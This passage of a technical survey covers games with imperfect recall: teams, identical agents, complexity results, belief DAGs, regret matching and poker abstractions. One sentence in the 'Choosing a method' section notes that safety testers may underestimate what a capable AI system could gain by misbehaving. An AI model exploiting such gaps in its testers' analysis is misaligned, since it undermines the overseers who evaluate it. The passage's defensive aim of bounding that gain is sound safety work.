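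Average losses in experiments are far smaller. Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs between 0 and 1 and found that the price of uncorrelation was about 1.15 with three players and many actions. In Celli and Gatti's random trees with three players and 2,048 leaves, private communication was on average less than twice as good as a shared coin, although the ratio can exceed 45 in the worst case.

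These averages are a poor guide to games like bridge. When payoffs are random and each player has a hundred actions, teammates who choose at random average about 0.5 whatever the adversary does. No team can get more than 1, so the price can hardly exceed 2. But in bridge and the signalling game, success depends on particular combinations of actions, so random play does badly. In one structured class of games, where firms compete on price, Basilico and colleagues found that correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

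### Identical agents with one policy

In the games above, every member knows which member they are, but identical copies of a program may not. If several copies run the same policy and see the same things, they must all use the same probabilities, like a driver who cannot tell one exit from another. A coordinator for these copies would be absentminded, because it would pass through the same information set once for each copy.

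Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give an example with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. If both taxis choose work with probability *p*, they serve different groups with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so their expected payoff is

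1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1.5. Taxis that could follow different policies would get 2.

Neither taxi can improve on 1.5 alone, because if one tosses a coin, the other has an even chance of matching it whatever it does. Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds in general when all players have the same payoff. If no small change that identical agents make together would help, then no change by a single agent would help either, however large. They argue by contradiction:

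1. Suppose one of *k* agents could gain δ on average by switching to some action.
2. Let all *k* agents shift a small probability ε to that action.
3. The chance that this changes exactly one agent's action is about *k*ε, and the average gain is then δ. The chance that it changes two or more is roughly proportional to ε².
4. If ε is small enough, the gain outweighs any loss from several agents changing at once. The small joint change would therefore help, which contradicts the assumption.

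A change by one agent corresponds to a change on only one of the absent-minded driver's visits, so the agents' shared policy is a CDT equilibrium.

The theorem matters for machine learning because developers often train many agents with one shared set of parameters. If training reaches a local optimum, developers can improve the result only by retraining at least two agents. The taxis get from 1.5 to 2 only if one always goes home and the other always goes to work.

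A shared policy that randomises can also be unstable. If one taxi drifts slightly towards work, the other does better by always going home. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared policy is stable under small joint changes only if it does not randomise. In games with random payoffs and two to five players, the best shared policy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the game's size. In games designed to reward everyone for choosing the same action, the best shared policy they found was always stable.

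Trying to break the symmetry by chance is not always worthwhile. In another of their examples, ten robots get a reward of 1 if all choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. If each robot chooses *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, exactly one chooses *b* only 39% of the time. The reward for the second outcome would have to be more than about 2.6 for this to beat choosing *a*.

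Emmons and colleagues extend their theorem to several teams with opposing interests. If each team's shared policy is locally optimal against the others, no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. But such policies may not exist. The calling game has none when the two callers share a policy, for the same reason that it has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

A shared coin solves this problem because the callers can use it to choose which face they will both call. It would not help the taxis, since both would see the same result and follow the same policy. Identical agents that need to act differently need something to tell them apart. For example, each taxi could have a number, and the policy could send taxi 1 home and taxi 2 to work.

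## Computing strategies for teams and forgetful players

A team can carry out only some of the plans open to a player with full memory, and this restriction makes its best plan hard to find. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, a computer can find an optimal strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. It works with the probability that a player makes a whole sequence of moves, not the probability of each single move. With perfect recall, only one sequence of the player's moves leads to each information set, and the probabilities of the sequences that continue from there must add up to the probability of that one. These are linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly.

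A forgetful player can reach one information set by several sequences and must use the same probabilities after each. This constraint is not linear. If we use the probabilities of single moves instead, the expected payoff is a polynomial, because each leaf contributes its payoff times the product of the probabilities along its path. The absent-minded driver's 4*p* − 3*p*² is an example.

Conversely, every polynomial is the expected payoff of some one-player game. To get 3*xy* − 2*x*², let chance pick one of two branches at even odds. In one branch, the player earns 6 if it takes a certain action at information set A (probability *x*) and then another at B (probability *y*). In the other, it visits A twice and loses 4 if it takes the first action both times. All other endings give 0. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* sets out the general construction, which takes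 polynomial time. A fast method for forgetful players would therefore also be a fast method for maximising any polynomial over probabilities, a problem known to be hard.

### NP-hard even for one player

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that finding the best strategy is NP-hard even for a lone player who is not absentminded. Carminati and colleagues give a short proof, adapted from one by Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern. It starts from a logic puzzle with a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, and this is a standard NP-complete problem. The proof turns the puzzle into a game for two teammates with no opponent:

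1. Chance picks a clause, and then one of its three variables.
2. Player 1 sees only the variable and declares it true or false.
3. Player 2 sees only the clause and names one of its variables.
4. The team wins if Player 2 names the variable that chance picked and Player 1's value for it satisfies the clause.

A plan for Player 1 assigns true or false to every variable. Player 2's best plan is to name a variable whose value satisfies the clause, if there is one, and this matches the variable that chance picked with probability 1/3. The team therefore wins with probability 1/3 times the share of clauses that the assignment satisfies. It can reach 1/3 only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can find the team's best plan can solve the puzzle. Even an approximate answer is NP-hard to find if the allowed error is a small enough constant.

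An imperfect-recall game with an opponent may have no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Wichardt published a two-player zero-sum example in 2008, and the heads-or-tails calling game is another. Deciding whether a given game has such an equilibrium is also hard. Researchers usually compute the maxmin value instead, because it always exists.

### When both sides forget

Carminati and colleagues work out how much harder the problem becomes when the opponent is also a team. They ask whether one team can guarantee a given payoff, up to a small error:

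| | Against a single player | Against another team |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates share a coin (TMECor) | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Teammates randomise independently (TME) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

"Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

- *NP* contains questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as whether an assignment satisfies every clause.
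- *Δ₂ᴾ* contains questions that a computer could answer quickly if it could consult an NP solver many times, basing each query on the earlier answers. One example is whether the last variable is true in the satisfying assignment that comes last in dictionary order.
- *Σ₂ᴾ* contains questions of the form "is there a choice for me that works against every choice of yours?" Here even checking a proposed strategy is hard, because it means finding the other team's best reply.

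A shared coin makes the problem easier because averaging two correlated strategies gives another correlated strategy, so an algorithm can approach a solution by repeatedly computing best replies. Averaging two independent strategies usually gives one that the teammates could carry out only with a shared coin. Both results for two teams hold even if the number of players is fixed and the game has no chance moves.

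### The belief game

For teams with a shared coin, Carminati and colleagues convert the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall, the *belief game*. The coordinator from the previous section sees what each member sees and then forgets it. The belief game replaces the coordinator with another imaginary player, the planner, who never learns anything that the team would later forget. To make up for this, the planner gives instructions for every situation a member might be in.

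The construction needs a test for what the team will forget. Two positions at the same depth of the tree are *connected* if some information set of the team contains both of them, or contains a later position from each. The team then either cannot tell them apart now or will lose the difference later. The planner proceeds as follows:

1. It starts at the root, which is the only possible position.
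2. It issues a *prescription*, which names one action for each of the team's information sets that the current position might belong to.
3. The member whose turn it is knows their own information set and follows the matching part.
4. The planner lists every position that could come next. Its own prescription rules some out, while moves by chance or the opponent could lead anywhere.
5. It divides the list into connected groups and learns which group contains the true position. This group is its new *belief*, and it issues the next prescription.

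In the signalling game, Player 1 sees a bit and announces 0 or 1, and then Player 2 and the opponent both guess the bit. The positions "bit 0" and "bit 1" are connected, because Player 2 may later hear the same announcement after either. The planner therefore doesn't learn the bit, and has four possible prescriptions for Player 1:

| Prescription | Belief after hearing 0 | Belief after hearing 1 |
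|---|---|---|
| Announce the bit | The bit is 0 | The bit is 1 |
| Announce the opposite | The bit is 1 | The bit is 0 |
| Always announce 0 | Either bit | Cannot happen |
| Always announce 1 | Cannot happen | Either bit |

Next, the planner prescribes a guess for Player 2. Its best strategy is to choose between the top two prescriptions with equal probability, then have Player 2 guess the bit the planner has worked out. This produces the coded announcement from the previous section, which gives the team its TMECor value of 0. The planner's memory of which prescription it gave replaces the shared coin.

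The teammates don't need a planner during play, because they can draw one of the planner's pure strategies beforehand and each work through it privately. Carminati and colleagues prove that the pure strategies of the team game and the belief game match one to one and earn the same payoffs, so a solution to the belief game is also a solution for the team.

The drawback is that the belief game can be much larger than the original game. For a game of depth *d* with at most *b* actions at each node, the belief game can have up to *b*^(*d*(2*k* + 1)) nodes, where *k* measures how much the team can forget. A simple three-player poker game with eight cards has 8,401 nodes, and its belief game has about 618 million.

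### Merging repeated beliefs

Most of these nodes are copies, because the belief game records how the planner arrived at each belief, although only the belief affects what can happen next. In the signalling game, the team can reach "bit 0, announced 0, guessed 0" by telling the truth or by always announcing 0. The belief game has a separate copy of the rest of the game for each route.

The *team belief DAG* (directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows with no loops) stores each belief once, even when several routes lead to it. An algorithm builds it directly from the original game, without writing out the belief game. For the eight-card poker game, the team's DAG has about 15.6 million arrows. The saving in size grows with the depth of the game. If the players repeat the signalling game each time it reaches one particular ending, up to a fixed number of rounds, the belief game grows exponentially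 with the number of rounds, while the DAG grows only linearly.

Earlier methods grouped positions using only information that is public to the team under every plan. The belief DAG also uses the team's current plan. That plan can rule out a position that was the only link between two others, splitting a large belief into smaller ones. In one artificial game with 16 chance outcomes, this cut the graph from 30 million arrows to about 1,000.

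### Information complexity

The number *k* is the game's *information complexity*. Two positions belong to the same group if they are connected, directly or through a chain of others. For each group, each team has a list of its members' latest information sets at every position in it, except those that a later set already implies. The longest list for either team has *k* entries. If all members of a team always know the same things, each of its lists has one entry and its coordinator has perfect recall.

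In the signalling game, *k* is 3. When Player 2 has heard "0", the list contains Player 1's two information sets, "saw 0" and "saw 1", and Player 2's "heard 0".

If the original game has |*H*| nodes, each side's DAG has at most

|*H*|(*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1)

arrows. The main factor comes from counting what a plan can do at the *k* information sets in a group. At each one, the plan either never gets there or takes one of *b* actions, which gives (*b* + 1)*ᵏ* combinations. For the signalling game this is 3³ = 27, while the true number is 8.

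The exponent no longer contains the depth of the game, but *k* can be large. In four-player Texas hold'em with two teams of two, each player can hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, so the best general bound on *k* is 2,652. A bound exponential in this number is far too large to be useful for solving the full game.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, nobody can improve the bound very much. Carminati and colleagues turn another hard problem into a team game to show that the bound must include *b*. The problem is to find a group of *m* points in a network that are all directly linked to each other. In the game, chance gives each of two teammates a number from 1 to *m*, and each names a point. They must name the same point if their numbers are equal and two linked points otherwise. They can always win only if the network contains such a group. Here *k* is at most 2*m*, however many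 points the network has, so the difficulty of searching a large network comes entirely from the number of actions.

Teams that never forget their own actions, for example because all moves are public, are an exception. For these teams, one can replace each choice among many actions with a series of two-way choices, which leaves *k* unchanged and reduces the exponential factor to 3*ᵏ*.

### Regret minimisation on the graph

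The belief DAG describes what each side can do, but an algorithm still has to find good strategies. Carminati and colleagues use *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), the method behind several poker programs that beat professionals. CFR plays the game against itself many times, with a separate learner at each decision point. The learner's *regret* for an action is how much more it would have earned in total by always taking that action. Under the simplest rule, *regret matching*, the learner plays each action with probability proportional to that action's regret, treating negative regrets as zero. If the regrets for three actions are 3, 1 and −2, it plays them with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

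On a DAG, each round has two passes. The algorithm moves down the graph to compute how likely the planner is to reach each belief, adding up the probabilities of all the routes to it. It then moves back up and credits the resulting payoffs to every route. Each round takes time proportional to the number of arrows.

In a zero-sum game, the two sides' average strategies approach an equilibrium if average regret shrinks to zero. After *T* rounds, the error is at most proportional to

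|*H*| √(*k* log *b* / *T*),

so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum. The DAG can also represent other games, but CFR then leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium.

### How well it works

Carminati and colleagues tested the method on 20 versions of three standard games: Kuhn poker (each player gets one card), Leduc poker (two rounds of betting), and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. They compared it with *column generation*, which starts with a few joint plans for each side, solves the game restricted to those plans, adds each side's best reply, and repeats. The existing code for column generation handled only two teammates against one opponent, so the comparison covers 13 of the 20 games. The table gives the total time to build five of these games and solve them to within an error of 0.0001.

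| Three-player game | Nodes | *k* | Team belief DAG | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, up to 5 bets a round, 2 ranks | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 s | over 6 h |
| Liar's Dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |
| Leduc poker, 1 bet a round, 5 ranks | 98,606 | 10 | 21 s | 28 min |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | out of memory | 1.4 s |

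The DAG was faster in all eight games of Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, although it ran on one processor thread and column generation could use four. It lost to column generation in the three largest games of Kuhn poker. Tree size is a poor guide to which method will do better, since the DAG solved a game with 1.3 million nodes in under a minute but ran out of memory on one with 33,001. The DAG does worse when *k* is large, and in Kuhn poker *k* rises with every extra card. Column generation doesn't have to list all the prescriptions, so it does well when a few joint plans are enough. Combining the two approaches might work well on both kinds of game, but Carminati and colleagues leave this to future work.

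### When players forget only their own actions

Some kinds of forgetting don't make strategies harder to compute. One is *A-loss recall*, where every loss of memory comes from the player forgetting its own actions. That is, for any two nodes in the same information set, the player's own past is either identical or first differs at an action it took. The coordinator in the calling game has A-loss recall because it forgets only the first call. The coordinator in the signalling game does not, because it forgets the bit, which chance chose.

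A lone player with A-loss recall can find its best strategy in polynomial time. It loses nothing by playing a pure strategy, and a player who knows which pure strategy it is following can work out its earlier actions. The same reasoning applies to a team with a shared coin, since the members learn from the coin which pure strategy they are following. This reasoning fails for a player who randomises independently at each information set. Finding such a player's maxmin value against an opponent is NP-hard, even if the opponent has perfect recall.

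Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) show how to turn games without A-loss recall into games with it. In their running example, someone rolls a die with faces 0, 1 and 2, and then Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. They win if their choices match after an even roll or differ after an odd one. Alice learns only whether the roll was a 2, and Bob learns nothing. If we treat the team as one player, that player knows whether the roll was a 2 when choosing as Alice but has forgotten it when choosing as Bob, so the game does not have A-loss recall.

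Letting Bob choose first solves the problem. Neither player sees the other's choice, so the order doesn't affect the payoffs. The combined player now makes Bob's choice with no information, then makes Alice's with her information about the roll, having forgotten only Bob's choice. Gimbert and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such a reordering whenever one exists, in time proportional to the size of the game. It finds an information set that every path in a connected part of the game passes through, moves it to the front, and repeats this on what follows.

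Reordering fails if Bob can see Alice's coin but not the die. For such cases, Gimbert and colleagues add decisions to paths that did not previously include them and adjust the payoffs to compensate. If *z* is the probability of some action at an added two-action decision, then

*xy* = *xyz* + *xy*(1 − *z*),

so a term that did not involve *z* keeps its value. They prove that this can turn any game without absentmindedness into one with A-loss recall. The simplest version puts every information set on every path, which amounts to listing all the pure strategies.

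Their algorithm finds the smallest equivalent game, which may be much smaller than that. But they construct games of size proportional to *n*² for which the smallest equivalent game grows like 2ⁿ. The transformation therefore moves the difficulty from solving the game to writing it down, and helps only when the equivalent game is small.

### Absentminded players

The belief game cannot handle absentmindedness, which features in many of the 61 one-player problems of Tewolde and colleagues. The 61 problems include the tests of AI systems mentioned earlier, random trees, and search problems, which resemble Battleship played by someone who remembers hits but forgets misses.

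They apply regret matching to these problems by placing a learner at each information set and aiming for a CDT equilibrium, a strategy that the player cannot improve by changing its action on a single visit. The absent-minded driver shows how this works. Let him start by continuing with probability 1/2, where one extra "continue" would raise his payoff. His regret for continuing is then positive and his regret for exiting negative, so he switches to always continuing. That turns out badly, and his regret for exiting shoots up. With a variant called RM⁺, which resets negative regrets to zero after every round, his probability of continuing goes

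0.5 → 1 → 0.2 → 0.656 → 0.664,

and is already close to the best value of 2/3.

Tewolde and colleagues compared regret matching with *gradient descent*, which takes small steps in the direction that improves the payoff fastest, and with AMSGrad, a version that adapts its step sizes. They also ran Gurobi, a commercial solver that looks for the true optimum.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it had the best payoff, including ties |
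|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM⁺ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Regret matching clearly beat plain gradient descent. In a testing problem with about 4 million nodes, the regret matching variant RM⁺ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. The comparison with AMSGrad is closer. In a search problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad converged in 23 minutes with a payoff of 15.87, while RM⁺ needed more than three hours but reached 16.36. AMSGrad's figures come from the best of 27 settings for each problem, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune.

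Of these methods, only Gurobi can confirm that a strategy is optimal. Among the problems for which Tewolde and colleagues list individual results, the faster methods found the optimum whenever Gurobi finished. But in one random problem with 35,000 nodes, RM⁺ settled at a payoff of 0.92, while Gurobi had found a payoff of 1.00 before its time ran out. Tewolde and colleagues also construct a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both end up arbitrarily far below the optimum.

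### Proving that a strategy is the best

*Sum-of-squares* methods can supply the missing proof. To show that no strategy earns more than *t*, it is enough to write *t* minus the payoff as a sum of squares, since squares are never negative. For the driver,

4/3 − (4*p* − 3*p*²) = 3(*p* − 2/3)².

The right-hand side is never negative, so he cannot average more than 4/3. It equals zero only at *p* = 2/3, so that is his best strategy.

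In larger games, a computer searches for such a formula, with extra terms to account for the fact that probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. It begins with polynomials of low degree and raises the degree level by level. Each level is a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle reliably, and gives an upper limit on the payoff that is at least as tight as the one before. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* proves several guarantees for a lone player:

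- The limits always converge to the best achievable payoff, though this may take infinitely many levels.
- A refined version reaches it after finitely many levels for almost all payoffs.
- Without absentmindedness, another version is exact by level ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the number of information sets.
- If the payoff is *SOS-concave*, meaning that a sum-of-squares formula shows that it always curves downwards, the lowest level is enough. The driver's payoff has this property.

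With several players, the method proposes a candidate equilibrium, checks whether anyone can gain by deviating, and excludes the candidate if someone can. For almost all payoffs, it finishes after finitely many steps, either finding a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies or proving that none exists.

In tests on random one-player games with three actions per information set, the method found and certified the best strategy in every game for which the paper reports a time. Gradient descent reached the same optimum in 71% to 88% of its attempts on average, depending on the size of the game, but in some games it did so in only about 1%. Certifying the optimum can be slow. For polynomials of degree 4, the method's average running time rose from 0.02 seconds with two information sets to 44 minutes with nine. With two information sets and degree 16, it was 28 minutes. Tewolde and colleagues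 ran regret matching on some problems with hundreds of information sets.

### Choosing a method

A designer of a single agent, or of a team without an adversary, should start with the test for reordering if no agent is absentminded. The test takes little computation and may show that the problem is easy.

If a team faces an adversary and can share a secret coin, the next step is to estimate *k*. The belief DAG suits games where *k* is around ten or less, like those where it did well. Column generation is better when members hold many possible private hands. The designer may be able to lower *k* by letting teammates share more of what they know during play, provided the adversary can't listen in.

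Teams that cannot share a coin have no comparable method. Sum-of-squares can solve very small cases, but larger ones need local search, which comes without a guarantee. Giving the members a shared coin is usually better, if possible.

For an absentminded agent, RM⁺ from many random starting points is a sensible default, with AMSGrad as an alternative if there is time to tune it. A designer testing an AI system for safety should be more careful, because a search that stops at a poor strategy may lead them to underestimate what a capable system could gain by misbehaving. For such tests, shrinking the model to a few information sets is worthwhile, so that a sum-of-squares proof can put an upper limit on that gain.

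## Forgetting detail to make large games solvable

The proof that memory never hurts a lone player assumes that remembering uses no resources, but in large games it takes a lot of storage, because most of the methods in the previous section store numbers for every information set. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, a poker game with fixed bet sizes, each player has about 10¹⁴ information sets, and storing a single strategy would take petabytes. Programmers therefore solve an *abstraction*, a smaller game made by merging information sets or removing actions, and use its strategy in the full game. A program that forgets old details can use the space to make finer distinctions about the present, so forgetting can make it a stronger player even if no opponent knows about it.

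### The budget argument

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. The dealer then reveals three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each deal. A program can shrink the game by sorting hands into categories according to how likely they are to win.

Suppose there are *r* rounds and the program uses *b* categories in each. If it remembers them all, it can face *b*ʳ different sequences by the last round and has to store a separate strategy for each. Yet it has only *b* categories for what is new in that round. If it forgets the earlier categories, it can spend all *b*ʳ cases on the current hand. With eight categories and four rounds, the numbers are:

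| Round | Cases to store | New categories if it remembers | Categories for the current hand if it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Flop | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| Turn | 512 | 8 | 512 |
| River | 4,096 | 8 | 4,096 |

(Both programs also remember the betting, which multiplies the number of cases by the same factor for each.)

Early distinctions add especially many cases when a program remembers them. There are 169 different starting hands if we ignore the names of the suits. A program that told them all apart and never forgot them would need 169 × 8³ = 86,528 cases on the river, 21 times as many as before. A program that forgets them after the first round needs only 161 extra cases in total.

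The argument shows that forgetting frees space, but not that the new detail is worth more than the old. That depends on the game.

### The first programs that forgot

Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues (2009), in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, tested the idea by having poker programs play each other. Three of the limit hold'em programs had the budget in the table, about 23 million information sets with betting included. The first remembered everything. The second distinguished all 169 starting hands but forgot them on the flop. The third forgot its old categories in every round and used the finer ones in the last column. The tests also included larger programs that remembered everything and used 12 or 14 categories a round.

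In the limit game, forgetting alone made almost no difference. The three small programs tied with each other, and the third lost slightly less to the larger programs than the first did.

The results were very different in no-limit hold'em, where a player can bet all their chips at any time. The program that forgot in every round beat the same-sized program that remembered by 327 thousandths of a small bet per hand, with a margin of error of 64. It also beat the 12-category program by 134, although that program's strategy was about five times as large. Waugh and colleagues suggest this is because a player facing an all-in bet mainly needs to know how strong their hand is now.

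In the limit game, the gain came from using the space saved by forgetting for a new kind of information. A hand's strength does not show whether it comes from the player's private cards or from the shared ones, which also help the opponent. Waugh and colleagues sorted the shared cards into 20 types on the flop and divided each type into three on the turn. Their largest program with this information beat the similarly sized 14-category program by 7 ± 2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. It later won an event at the 2008 AAAI Computer Poker Competition, and a program that forgot its starting hand won the no-limit event.

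### From erasing the past to blurring it

Imperfect-recall abstraction soon became the standard approach. Kroer and Sandholm (2014) note in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* that the winning no-limit programs at the annual competition had used it for several years. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* that DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, which all beat professional players, sorted hands by a method that ignores earlier rounds completely.

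Fu and colleagues argue that this is too much forgetting. They counted how many categories such methods could ever distinguish, however much storage they had, and how many they could distinguish if they also used the hand's past:

| Round | Different hands | Distinguishable without the past | Distinguishable with the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
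| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

The number drops sharply on the river because no more cards are to come. Such a method then considers only how often the hand wins, ties or loses against the 990 hands the opponent could hold. It treats two hands with the same record as identical, even if one was strong from the start and the other was weak until the last card. The 2009 program's 4,096 river categories were well below this limit, but a program with room for a million could not fill them, so forgetting everything makes less sense as storage grows.

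More categories usually help, so this comparison does not show whether information about past rounds is still useful when the number of categories is fixed. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *KrwEmd*. They describe a hand by its chances of winning, tying and losing in the current round and in each earlier one. To compare two hands, they measure how far apart these chances are in each round and add up the differences, weighting each round. Hands with a small total difference go into the same category. The program still has imperfect recall, but it keeps approximate information about earlier rounds instead of discarding it all.

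Their test game has 40 cards and three rounds, and is small enough to compute a strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much it loses, compared with equilibrium play, against the opponent best able to beat it. They first allowed 3,957 categories in the last round, the most that a method that ignores the past can distinguish in this game. The new method was less exploitable with every set of weights they tried. It also beat two standard forgetful methods when all three had only 396 categories.

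The best weights depended on the budget. From the latest round to the earliest, they were 7, 5 and 3 with 3,957 categories, and 16, 4 and 1 with 396. This fits the budget argument, since a smaller budget should favor concentrating on the latest round. Fu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to Texas hold'em, but they tested the method only in the small game.

### Losing the guarantee of convergence

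Waugh and colleagues trained their 2009 programs with CFR, the self-play method from the previous section. The proof that CFR approaches an equilibrium requires the average of several strategies to earn the average of their payoffs. This can fail when a player forgets, as one of Waugh and colleagues' examples shows.

The first player moves left or right, and the second player sees the move. She can pass, which costs her 1, or play on. If she plays on, she forgets the move and has to name it. She gains 2 if she is right and loses 10 if she is wrong. As in the guessing game, she has two safe plans: to play on only after "left", or only after "right". Against an opponent who moves at random, each plan earns her 1/2 on average. If she averages the two plans at each information set, however, she passes half the time and otherwise guesses at random. Her expected payoff is then

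1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × (1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 10) = −2.5.

CFR can still run on an abstraction like this if the player is never absentminded and cannot reach the same later information set by taking different actions at an earlier one. Programs that forget cards but remember all the betting meet both conditions. However, CFR is no longer guaranteed in general to produce a good result. Winning competitions is only partly reassuring, because a program that beats the opponents who entered could still be easy for a better opponent to exploit.

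### When a finer abstraction gives a worse strategy

A second objection applies to abstraction in general, even when nobody forgets anything. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) shows that a program with a more detailed model of the game can find a worse strategy than one with a less detailed model.

They used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player has one private card, and there is one shared card. They solved various abstractions of the game, all with perfect recall, and measured how exploitable the resulting strategies were in the full game. The abstractions differ in how well players can tell their private cards apart. Once the shared card appears, a player in an abstraction learns only whether it matches their private card.

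| What the program distinguishes | What the opponent in its model distinguishes | Exploitability (thousandths of a small bet per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Kings from other cards | Kings from other cards | 272 |
| Jacks, queens and kings | Jacks, queens and kings | 360 |
| No private cards | Everything | 219 |
| Kings from other cards | Everything | 69 |
| Jacks, queens and kings | Everything | 55 |

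In the first two rows, letting both players tell jacks from queens makes the program's strategy easier to exploit. The strategy is even easier to exploit, at 460, when the program has full information but its model opponent cannot distinguish any private cards. That is more than twice the figure for a program that ignores its own card until the shared card appears but whose model opponent has full information.

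This seems to conflict with the proof that more information never lowers a player's maxmin value. A simplified version of an example from Waugh and colleagues shows why it does not. The program chooses A or B, the opponent chooses C or D, and the program's payoffs are:

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Program plays A | 8 | 0 |
| Program plays B | 5 | 6 |

Suppose plan A requires telling two hands apart, so a program with a coarse abstraction can only play B. Suppose also that the opponent in the program's model can only play C.

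- *With the coarse abstraction*, the program plays B. In the full game, this guarantees it 5.
- *With a finer abstraction of its own hands*, it can also play A, which earns 8 against C. It therefore always plays A, which guarantees it nothing in the full game, because a real opponent can play D.

The finer abstraction raised the program's maxmin value from 5 to 16/3, which it could secure by playing B eight times out of nine. But the program was solving for the best reply to an opponent who never plays D, rather than the strategy with the best guarantee against the real opponent. The extra information gave it a new way to exploit a weakness that the real opponent does not have.

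The anomaly disappears if the model leaves the opponent unabstracted. Solving the model then finds the strategy with the best guarantee in the full game among those the program's abstraction allows. A finer abstraction keeps all of these strategies and adds more, so the guarantee cannot get worse. Waugh and colleagues prove this for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, and the last three rows of the Leduc table follow the expected order. However, a game with one unabstracted player is usually still too large to solve.

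It is hard to tell how often this problem arises in practice. Waugh and colleagues did not design Leduc hold'em or their abstractions to produce it, so they expected it to be common in larger poker games. But they also observed that, roughly speaking, the program that solved the largest abstraction had won the competition every year. Fu and colleagues tested their hand categories with and without an abstracted opponent, and the methods ranked in the same order each time. A designer with the resources to do so should run the same check on a small version of the game before moving to a finer abstraction.

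### Abstractions with guarantees

Some imperfect-recall abstractions do have guarantees. In *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012), Lanctot and colleagues proved the first bound on CFR's regret for a general class of games in which players forget. The bound also applies when the player uses the resulting strategy in the full game. In a dice version of poker, a form of noughts and crosses with hidden moves, and the bluffing game Bluff, imperfect recall saved a lot of memory and increased regret only slightly.

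Their class allows a program to merge two information sets only if the games that follow are sufficiently alike. Each ending that can follow one set must be paired with an ending that can follow the other, so that the players' actions match in the abstraction and the chance probabilities are the same up to a constant factor. The condition on chance probabilities is so strict that the program may be unable to merge anything in a game where every chance probability differs slightly from the others.

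Kroer and Sandholm relax the condition by allowing the probabilities to differ and counting the differences as errors. For each pair of merged information sets, they measure three:

- the *reward error*, which is how much the payoffs at paired endings differ;
- the *transition error*, which is how much the probabilities of later chance moves differ, multiplied by the payoffs at stake;
- the *distribution error*, which is how much the player's beliefs about where they are within each set should differ, again multiplied by the payoffs.

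An information set contributes

2 × (reward error + transition error) + distribution error

to the bound, weighted by how likely chance and the other players are to lead there. Adding up these contributions, for whichever of the player's own actions make the total largest, gives a number ε. If the players use an equilibrium of the abstraction in the full game, none of them can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy.

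Kroer and Sandholm's bound is much tighter than the earlier one from Lanctot and colleagues. It grows only with the number of information sets that one player can meet in a single play, rather than with the total number in the game. It also weights errors by their probability. In poker, for example, there is at least one opposing hand against which a pair of aces wins and a pair of kings loses. If only the largest possible error counts, aces are therefore as different from kings as they are from twos. Weighting by probability makes aces and kings much more similar, as poker players would expect.

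Kroer and Sandholm also avoid the hardness of solving games with imperfect recall. A similar bound holds for any strategy with low regret at every information set, and CFR can find one, so the program does not have to find an equilibrium of the abstraction. In their experiments on dice poker, the bound ranged from roughly the actual regret to about a hundred times as much. At the upper end, it is too loose for a designer to tell whether a strategy is good or mediocre.

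### Choosing what to remember

Finding the abstraction with the smallest error bound for a given number of information sets is NP-complete, even with a single player and a tree only two levels high. But Kroer and Sandholm have a fast method for merging information sets at one level of the tree when the payoffs are on the same scale, and the resulting error bound is at most twice the smallest possible.

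Berker and colleagues work in the other direction, starting with a forgetful player and allowing *k* splits. Each split divides one information set into two, which restores a little memory. They prove that finding the best *k* splits is NP-hard in one-player games, even with an oracle that instantly gives the best achievable payoff in any such game.

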